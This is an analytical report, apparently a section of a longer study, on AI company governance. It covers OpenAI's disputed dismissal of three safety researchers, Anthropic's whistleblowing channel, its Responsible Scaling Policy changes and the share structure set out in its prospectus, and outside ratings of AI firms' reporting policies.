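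OpenAI has also not publicly shown that any of the three gave The Information its story. All three deny it, and Greenblatt told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. But OpenAI's allegation may cover more than that leak. An employee could break confidentiality rules by telling an outside researcher a secret, even if nobody passed it to a journalist.

The timing somewhat supports the researchers' side, because OpenAI dismissed them while they were pressing it on monitoring and outside access. But the investigation also followed a news story about a closely guarded design, so a leak inquiry would have been unsurprising anyway. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July call for a slowdown, according to the researchers, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed most of them, so signing was probably not enough to get someone dismissed. Korbak had even posted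 that he was "very happy" he could say publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

Wang's account should be the easiest to check because it involves two messages that should be dated. She says she asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove her access to the inbox nearly a year earlier, and told the executive as soon as she opened the email. If the messages exist, they would support her claim of an honest mistake, and OpenAI has said it is "extremely forgiving" of those. They would not rule out other misconduct, which OpenAI has implied but not described.

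The two accounts could both be partly true. Managers might have found a real breach and treated it more harshly because the people involved were troublesome. Balesni has not ruled out an innocent explanation. After the Journal's report, he said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

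### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company accused him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov of leaking information. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. He said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

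In a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is right, the confidentiality breach alone would have led to a warning, and his report to the board led OpenAI to dismiss him instead.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation, according to an article by Sayidali and colleagues that argues for stronger whistleblower laws. Outsiders would find this dispute even harder to judge than a leak allegation, because publishing the evidence could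 also expose the male employee.

In all three disputes, OpenAI dismissed someone who had raised a concern and gave an unrelated reason. This pattern is grounds for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Many people at OpenAI criticise its approach to safety, so some of those it dismisses for ordinary misconduct will be critics too. Dismissals of critics also get far more press coverage than dismissals of people who never complained. A fairer test would compare how often OpenAI dismisses people who have raised concerns with how often it dismisses similar colleagues who haven't, but OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to do this.

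### How employment law tests for pretext

Many American courts examine retaliation claims in three steps from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. The employee first has to show that she did something the law protects, that her employer then acted against her, and that the two were probably connected. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its action. Finally, the employee has to prove that this reason is a pretext.

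If OpenAI honestly but wrongly concluded that Balesni had shared secrets, it treated him unfairly but did not necessarily retaliate against him. To show that a stated reason was a pretext, employees therefore usually look for signs that the employer did not believe it, such as changing its story, skipping its normal procedure, or keeping other employees who did the same thing.

California's general whistleblower law is more favourable to employees. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held that an employee need only show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose OpenAI would normally have given Korbak a warning for using Signal, but dismissed him because he had also complained about METR's access.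 OpenAI could lose even though he had broken the rule, provided the law protected his complaint.

The researchers might struggle to meet that last condition. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that California law protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not disclosures to private organisations or the press. Nolan (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* and concluded that the three probably did not qualify as whistleblowers.

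Bullock wrote before the researchers had given their side, however, and said he did not yet know what they had shared. Two of them now say OpenAI dismissed them for arguing about safety, which they did largely inside the company. A court could treat those arguments as internal reports, but the general whistleblower law covers only suspected lawbreaking, and giving METR too little access was not obviously illegal. California's newer law on AI safety reports covers only some warnings about catastrophic danger. The two researchers' claims could therefore fail before a court considered whether OpenAI's reasons were genuine.

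Lawyers suing OpenAI could demand its internal records. Without a lawsuit, an outsider would need OpenAI to release them voluntarily:

- the rules on messaging and outside contact that applied in August and September 2026;
- the investigation's findings, with the messages and access logs behind them;
- managers' discussions of the dismissals, including who made the decision and what they knew about the researchers' advocacy;
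- OpenAI's treatment of other staff who did similar things.

The last of these would probably be the most informative. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as "basic security best practice". If dozens of his colleagues used them with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it singled him out. If it dismissed everyone it caught using them, including people who had never criticised it, the claim of pretext would be much weaker. OpenAI's security staff questioned other employees too, so the company should already have some of this evidence.

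OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This is reasonable, but the three could resolve much of the privacy concern by consenting in writing to the release of their own records. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, though he predicted it would not.

### When a secret is also a safety concern

AI companies have good reasons to keep their model designs secret. A rival could use a leaked design to catch up without paying for the research, and a hostile government could use it too. If employees could excuse any leak by calling it a safety report, confidentiality rules would protect very little. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but it tells its employees not to share model architectures with them because the risk of a leak is too high.

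But Balesni and Korbak were worried about architecture itself, because they feared that new designs would leave people unable to follow a model's reasoning. Outside experts cannot fully assess that risk without knowing something about the design, so the same message could be both a useful warning and a breach of confidentiality. A company could cite the breach as a pretext for punishing the warning, and an employee could defend a careless leak by calling it a warning.

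Vague rules make this worse. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak believed he was following them. When rules are unclear, cautious employees avoid useful conversations that the company would have allowed. Managers can also more easily overlook a breach by someone they like and punish the same breach by someone they don't.

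A better rule would list what information staff may share, with whom outside the company and through which channels. Employees could request permission for anything else and keep a dated copy of the answer. The company would normally give a warning for a first minor breach, such as using the wrong app, and reserve dismissal for serious or deliberate ones. Such a rule would settle much of the dispute about Balesni, because a record would show whether he had permission and for what. Korbak would have known before the investigation began whether he could use Signal.

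OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could appoint an independent investigator to help answer the remaining questions, choosing someone with no business ties to the company and no part in the disputes over monitoring. METR would be a poor choice because it took part in the conversations and has since hired Greenblatt. The investigator could examine the original messages, ask managers why they acted, and compare the penalties with those in similar cases. Deleted messages would leave gaps, though Greenblatt or others might have kept copies.

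The investigator could then report whether each person had broken a rule and whether safety advocacy had influenced the penalty, without revealing anything about Astra's design. OpenAI would need to promise at the outset to publish the report, since it released only a summary of the WilmerHale review.

### The rules for outside assessors

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR is one of the four assessors in the November agreements, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. METR will at first examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements as worthwhile but well short of Altman's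 promise.

The agreements partly answer the researchers' request for clearer rules. Apollo, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, has published the terms of its agreement. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

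This makes accidental breaches less likely, because staff can check in advance whether they may talk to Apollo. But an employee who is not on the approved list cannot take a serious concern to the assessors without OpenAI finding out. Someone who had just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, at least two of them over outside contacts, might reasonably stay silent. She could still use OpenAI's anonymous hotline or go to a government agency, but would lose access to the outside experts best placed to judge a technical concern quickly.

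Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least learn of a refusal.

OpenAI says there are no standards yet for assessments of this kind and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. OpenAI could improve this further by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence, as long as the employee shared only the kinds of information the agreement already covers. It could then keep architecture off limits without learning who had come forward.

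### Measuring the chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His claim is plausible, but it is second-hand, comes from someone in a dispute with the company, and does not show how many people feel this way. OpenAI's staff have said almost nothing publicly about the dismissals. Fear could explain their silence, but so could ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues' employment.

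Monthly counts of reports to OpenAI's hotline and compliance staff, from well before October 2026 to well after it, would be better evidence, especially if they showed what proportion were anonymous. If named reports fell from 20 a month to 8 while anonymous ones rose from 5 to 17, the total would still be 25, but employees would apparently have become much less willing to identify themselves.

Hotline figures would miss people who had stopped reporting. An outside organisation could run an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had held back a safety concern in the past three months, and why. Repeating it every few months, ideally at other AI companies too, would help separate the effect of the dismissals from industry-wide anxiety. Without a survey from before October, researchers would have to rely on people's memories of how freely they used to speak. The assessors could also count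 how many employees declined to talk to them, though under Apollo's terms the people most worried about OpenAI's reaction might never contact them.

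## Anthropic's reporting policy and its rules as a listed company

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic runs a reporting channel for staff who think it has broken those rules. Its prospectus for a share offering, filed in October 2026, describes who can appoint and remove the directors who would have to act on a serious report.

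### How staff report a breach

The policy behind the channel dates from December 2025 and covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles lawbreaking and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. Employees and directors can use the channel. Research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models apparently can too, though AIWI wanted the company to clarify the extent of their access.

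People can report anonymously through NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for employers. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held this role in December 2025. Reports about the RSO go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also a founder.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has its own rules for the reporting channel, and these differ from the December policy in several places.

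| Subject | December 2025 policy, as AIWI describes it | RSP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, directors and apparently some research partners | Staff |
| Who receives reports | The RSO | A choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO |
| Reports about the RSO | The president | At least one recipient must be a director |
| Checks on the system | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews | Regular internal reviews of the RSP's implementation, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |

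The choice of recipients lets an employee who doubts the RSO's judgement go to someone else without having to accuse him of anything. The rule on reports about the RSO may change little, though, because Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, so sending such a report to her would satisfy both versions.

The RSP has no separate route for a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is Daniela's brother. An employee could take the complaint to an executive who does not report to the RSO, but that executive presumably reports to Dario Amodei. Sending such complaints to a director who is neither a founder nor an employee would avoid this conflict.

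Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct the problem if a report is right, and document what it found. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. This is firmer than OpenAI's policy, under which the company "may" tell its audit committee about serious allegations. But a quarterly update could come too late if a report concerns an imminent launch. The board hears sooner only if Anthropic has confirmed the breach and judged that it involves a material safety risk. In that case Anthropic may also tell the public, but it does not have to.

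The RSO could also end up judging complaints about his own decisions, because he approves decisions about developing and releasing models and interprets the RSP when its meaning is unclear. Suppose an engineer reports that one of Anthropic's published risk assessments left out a failed test. The RSO approved that assessment, so her report could count as a complaint about him and go to a director. But if Anthropic treats it as a complaint about the team that ran the test, the RSO could receive it himself and conclude that the RSP did not require Anthropic to include the test. Anthropic could avoid this by treating any complaint about a decision the RSO approved as a complaint about the RSO.

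Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It also says it will not use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and that any such clause will let people disclose that it exists. OpenAI's exit agreements met neither standard until May 2024. Anthropic's non-disparagement commitments do not cover confidentiality agreements, so a former employee could say that the company was being reckless but might get into trouble for revealing the details that would prove it.

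AIWI also asked why the December policy describes internal reports about the RSP as legally protected. Breaking the RSP is not necessarily illegal, and if no statute covers a report, the employee who made it is protected only by the company's promise.

### A channel tied to one policy

Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as specifically for potential violations of its commitments under the RSP, so the channel covers only what the RSP requires at the time, whereas OpenAI's current policy also covers safety concerns that involve no broken rule. Anthropic also lists other ways for staff to raise wider worries, including a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services.

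The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP shows why this limit matters. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the industry list. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

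Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If it paused to improve its safeguards while its rivals carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. That could leave the world less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

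Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, this means that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
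- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. This is a statement of intent, and an employee could hardly prove that the company had not strongly considered a pause.

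In January 2026, an engineer who discovered that Anthropic was training a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, before those safeguards were ready, could have reported a breach of the RSP, and the board would have had to hear about it. If she discovered the same thing in July, she would probably need to show that the model was highly capable and that Anthropic either had a clear lead or was less careful than all its relevant rivals. Few engineers know what rivals are about to release or how well they protect it. If she couldn't show this, her report would be a disagreement with Anthropic's judgement, which the RSP channel does not cover.

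She could still report breaches of the new procedures. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models and explains why the benefits justify them. Missing the deadline or leaving out the evaluations behind its assessment would be a breach. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the RSO make the final decision and tell the board and the trust afterwards. So an employee who knew that Anthropic had relied on the rivals argument without those approvals would have a strong complaint. But a Risk Report that openly described a serious danger and went through the right approvals would comply with the RSP, even if the decision to proceed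 was bad.

An employee also needs to see the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its full Risk Reports with all staff who held ordinary clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the full reports are guaranteed to fewer than 4 per cent of them. There are good security reasons for restricting access, but the redacted details could include the ones that reveal a breach.

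Critics of the February rewrite say Anthropic kept its pledge while doing so was easy, then amended it as a formality when keeping it might become burdensome. Defenders answer that changing a policy is different from violating it, and that the new RSP contains many rules Anthropic could still break.

The defenders are right about what counts as a breach, so the channel could not have helped someone who thought the rewrite was dangerous. The critics' argument is strongest as a reason not to rely on the company's promises. A pledge to pause is only worth much if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed this one before it was tested in that way. It is harder to say whether the new policy makes the world less safe. That depends on whether rivals would respond to a pause by slowing down or by taking Anthropic's customers, and nobody has much evidence about that.

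Anthropic can change the RSP fairly easily. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so staff and the public may get no warning. Some changes that look technical also alter what staff can report. In July, for example, Anthropic clarified that a model does not count as highly capable merely because AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, if other factors keep the overall pace of progress steady. This clarification narrows the circumstances in which the company must delay.

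A waiting period would help. If any change that weakened a commitment took effect only after 60 days, or needed the trust's consent, employees could object while the old rule still applied. Anthropic would keep the flexibility it wants but would have to plan further ahead.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed with the SEC on 26 October, describes an unusual division of power involving five classes of shares. Three of them carry votes but no claim on the company's profits.

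| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of other directors | No |
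| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

There is only one Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. The founders' voting power does not fall if they sell shares or Anthropic issues new ones. If they cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as all other shareholders' votes, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

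The founders' ownership is much smaller than their voting power. The amended prospectus lists each founder as holding between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some options. Dario Amodei reportedly owns about 2 per cent of Anthropic, which would put the founders' combined stake at around 14 per cent.

The Class F share was a late addition. Anthropic first submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June 2026, and Legal 500 found no founder share in it. Under that draft, the trust had control through its power over most of the board. A later draft added the founders' 50.1 per cent, with no expiry date.

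Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation generally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. The founders and the directors chosen by the trust could now each block such a decision. Everyday decisions, including whether to release a model, do not go to shareholders, so the Class F share affects them only indirectly.

### The trust and who can overrule it

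Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company's public purpose from giving way to investors' demands. The trustees should have expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic phased in their power to elect directors over time and as it raised money, and said they would choose a majority of the board within four years. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, presented the trust as an innovative way to develop AI responsibly. Berger and Simmerman are partners at Wilson Sonsini, the law firm advising Anthropic on its share offering.

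The trustees' power to choose directors is strong but slow. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could warn the directors they had chosen and, if that failed, replace them, but they couldn't order a delay. Since April 2026 the RSP has also let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The board could remove these review powers by amending the RSP, whereas the trust's right to elect directors is part of its Class T shares.

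In 2023, Anthropic already allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees would use their Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei and elected directors who dismissed him, the founders could probably override the trustees with the staff's support, provided Anthropic's staff were as loyal to him as OpenAI's were to Sam Altman in 2023. Tying votes to charitable pledges is a sensible precaution because it gives more weight to people who have promised to give their gains away. However, it doesn't reduce employees' loyalty to the founders or prevent them from threatening to resign.

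However, the founders cannot overrule the trust alone. If they wanted to abandon an important safety commitment and most of the staff disagreed, the employees could refuse to help. Anthropic's employees therefore have some formal influence over who governs the company, which OpenAI's employees did not have in 2023.

The trust's independence also depends on who serves on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was a trustee until 2026, when he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The background in law, governance and international affairs that Anthropic praised when it announced his appointment to the trust also suits him to the new job. Trustees who hope for a well-paid job at Anthropic may hesitate to confront its executives, even if they own no shares, though there is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper. A waiting period of two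 years or so between serving on the trust and working for the company would reduce this risk.

His departure left three trustees, although the prospectus envisages five. If they decide by majority vote, two people could choose most of the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies. thezvi adds that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experience running institutions helps in choosing directors, but judging a disputed Risk Report also takes technical knowledge, for which the trustees may have to rely on outside reviewers.

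### What a controlled company can leave out

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which summarises a CNBC report, attributes this to the trust's power to elect most of the board. Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' Class F share, which Anthropic planned to issue just before the offering so that the exemptions for controlled companies would apply from the first day of trading. The difference could matter if the founders' share eventually expired, because exemptions based on the trust's power might continue.

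A controlled company on Nasdaq doesn't need a majority of independent directors, nor does it need independent directors to set executives' pay or choose candidates for the board. An executive can therefore sit on its nominating committee. At most listed companies, independent directors handle nominations to stop executives from choosing their own supervisors. Anthropic's founders can already elect every director whom the trust does not, so an executive on the nominating committee adds little to their power over those seats. It would be more worrying if the committee also influenced which candidates the trustees considered.

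Anthropic still needs an independent audit committee, a code of conduct and a procedure for reviewing related-party transactions, but a Nasdaq listing does not require it to publish governance guidelines.

### Relatives, suppliers and investors

The clearest family tie in Anthropic's leadership is between Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board and also works for the company. At many companies, a chair from outside management leads the board's review of the chief executive. Anthropic's other directors could review him without her, but they would need to organise this themselves. The siblings also hold two of the seven founders' votes, so they need two more to control the Class F share.

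Google and Amazon hold Class N shares in Anthropic and also sell it much of its computing power. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses all the services, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. A supplier that could vote for directors might favour people who would keep buying from it, but Class N shares carry no votes on ordinary matters. This prevents a conflict of interest that a recusal policy would otherwise have to manage one decision at a time.

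The SEC's disclosure rule for related-person transactions covers shareholders with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, so it might not cover a supplier that held only non-voting shares, however large its investment. The prospectus gives the amounts anyway, because commitments of this size matter to investors.

Anthropic's contracts with suppliers put pressure on it not to delay its models, even if those suppliers have no votes. Anthropic reported total contractual obligations of $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and estimated that arrangements without fixed amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of June were about $132 billion, or roughly 15 per cent of the fixed total. The payments are spread over years, and revenue was growing quickly, so Anthropic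 could easily afford to delay one model by a month. A pause of a year or more would be much harder to afford, because most of the bills for computing power would still be due. A conflict-of-interest policy would not catch this pressure, because directors can feel it without having a private interest.

### Two readings of founder control

The founders argue that ordinary investors would push Anthropic to put profit first. In a draft of the filing that Reuters saw, Anthropic described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even in the long term. For example, directors could choose an extra month of testing, at a cost of $500 million, without fearing that shareholders would replace them.

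The founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their equity to charity lends this some support. If a founder owns 2 per cent of Anthropic, a $500 million loss costs that stake $10 million, but only $2 million of it comes out of what the founder will keep. The founders may still want Anthropic to win for other reasons, including a sincere belief that it would handle powerful AI better than its rivals, and that belief could lead someone to launch too early even if they didn't care about money.

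The counterargument is that outside shareholders do more than demand profit. Meta's investors spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to The Straits Times. Shareholders had so little influence partly because Mark Zuckerberg has voting control. Anthropic has acknowledged that its structure could also make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors, according to UA.News. This would protect careless directors as much as those who put safety first.

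Anthropic's structure is somewhat safer than Meta's because no single person controls the vote, and four founders would have to agree on a bad decision. But the founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, and two are siblings, so they are probably less likely to restrain one another than strangers would be.

The value of insulating the founders from shareholders depends mostly on how the founders use it, and the evidence so far is mixed. They dropped the unconditional pledge to pause eight months before filing the prospectus. thezvi reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the industry does too. Investors did not visibly force either choice. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for changing the RSP, and insulation from shareholders does not protect the mission from that pressure.

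It also weakens outside shareholders' check on self-dealing, a problem separate from safety. If a founder wanted Anthropic to buy a company he partly owned, they would have good reason to object but could not outvote the founders. It would be up to the trust's directors and the audit committee to stop the deal. This makes the trustees' choices even more important, because the trustees now have to guard against both ordinary self-dealing and catastrophic risk.

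### What listing makes public and enforceable

Before the filing, outsiders depended on Anthropic's own summaries to understand how the trust worked. They can now read who holds each class of shares, what those holders can vote on and how much the company owes its suppliers. They can also compare the seven drafts and see that the founders' share was added late.

Listing also allows more people to sue. If the prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, they can sue over it. A specific claim, such as that an outside reviewer had examined a Risk Report, would be easier to challenge than a general commitment to responsible AI. Shareholders with $2 million of stock can also sue over the directors' public benefit duty. Separately, Anthropic must now disclose waivers of its code of conduct.

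Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud on investors, for example if Anthropic told shareholders it had run a safety test that it never ran. It probably would not protect an employee who reported that a fully disclosed launch was reckless.

The RSP remains voluntary. If the board weakened it again, investors who objected could sell their shares or raise the matter at the next annual meeting, but they could not replace any director without the founders' support.

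## What other AI companies publish about their rules

Meta and Microsoft are listed companies, as are the parents of Google DeepMind (Alphabet) and xAI (SpaceX, since June 2026). All four are therefore subject to the kind of code of conduct and board committees that Anthropic is only now putting in place. Those rules grew out of worries about accounting, bribery and self-dealing, so they don't necessarily help someone who thinks a model is dangerous.

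The table compares the four with three Chinese developers. Much of it is based on the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks.

| Company | Governance guidelines | Conflict policy | Reporting policy | AI safety concerns | Data on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Public | In Google's public code | Channels in the code; no full public policy | Covered, by Google's own account | None found |
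| Meta | Public | In its public code | Channels in the code; complaint policy not public | Separate procedure in preparation | None found |
| Microsoft | Public | In its public code | Channels in the code | Not assessed | Annual statistics |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX promised to post them on listing | In SpaceX's public code | Hotline in SpaceX's code; xAI's own policy not public | None found in SpaceX's code | None found |
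| Alibaba Cloud | Not assessed | In Alibaba Group's public code | Short passage in the code | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | None found | Not assessed | None found | None found | None found |
| Z.ai | None found | Not assessed | None found | None found | None found |

A company marked "None found" may still have a private rule. Z.ai, for example, skipped the institute's survey questions about whistleblowing. The index leaves out Microsoft, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, though it mentions Microsoft's statistics as an example of good practice.

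In December 2026 the White House said that Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. The companies also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. The standards may give these American developers more to publish, but the reported terms do not include publishing them.

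### How two outside groups grade reporting policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, also grades how much companies disclose. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, sets out three levels:

- **Level 0:** the company states that it has a policy, gives a contact and makes a general promise not to retaliate.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy, including who is protected, what they can report, and how investigations and appeals work.
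- **Level 2:** it publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and whether staff trust it.

All six companies on the page reach Level 0, only OpenAI reaches Level 1, and none reaches Level 2. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral fail Level 1. In June 2026 the page still listed Anthropic as failing Level 1 too, which looks out of date because AIWI had already described the publication of Anthropic's policy as Level 1 transparency.

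AIWI acknowledges that it grades only disclosure, not the quality of the rules. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that showed frequent retaliation. Level 2 is still a realistic standard, as AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI companies have been less willing to publish them. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

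The Future of Life Institute rates disclosure on a similar scale, from nothing, through fragments, to a full public policy. It gives further credit if outsiders can read the documents the policy refers to and if the company publishes results. In the institute's 2025 edition, only OpenAI had published its full policy. Anthropic is the only company to have done so since.

The institute also scores quality, which AIWI's levels do not measure. It rates 29 features from 0 to 10, with 0 for a missing answer. The features fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. Most of the features come from international guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The overall score is the average of the five group scores, so each of the four AI features counts twice as much as each of the eight features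 on reporting channels.

| Company | Quality score, July 2026 | Main evidence | Grade for governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Survey answers | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | Survey answers and harassment policy | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Alibaba Group's code | D- |
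| Mistral | 0.5 | Short public statement | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | None | F |

A panel of seven experts chose the letter grades, based partly on each company's legal structure and how it has treated people who speak up.

Google DeepMind has not published a policy, but it scores within 0.1 points of Anthropic because the institute gives credit for what companies report about themselves. The institute gave Google 10 out of 10 for protecting people who go to the media after other channels fail, and 9 for exempting safety reports from non-disparagement agreements.

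Three months later, Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had just left Google DeepMind in Britain, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifelong ban for new hires but has not changed existing contracts.

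Google's survey answers could still be accurate if its internal policy overrides the contracts. But a researcher who had seen only her contract would reasonably think it forbade criticism for life.

Some scores for published policies are also debatable. OpenAI received full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, although its January 2026 policy has no such channel. The low scores for oversight of the system are more convincing. No company earned any points for measuring whether its channel works or for having an outsider certify it. Meta's training programme was the only feature in that group to earn points.

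### AI laboratories inside listed companies

An AI lab owned by a listed company, as Google DeepMind is by Alphabet, can use its parent's hotline, investigators and independent directors from the start. But Alphabet's board also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing, so a disagreement about one model may never reach it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

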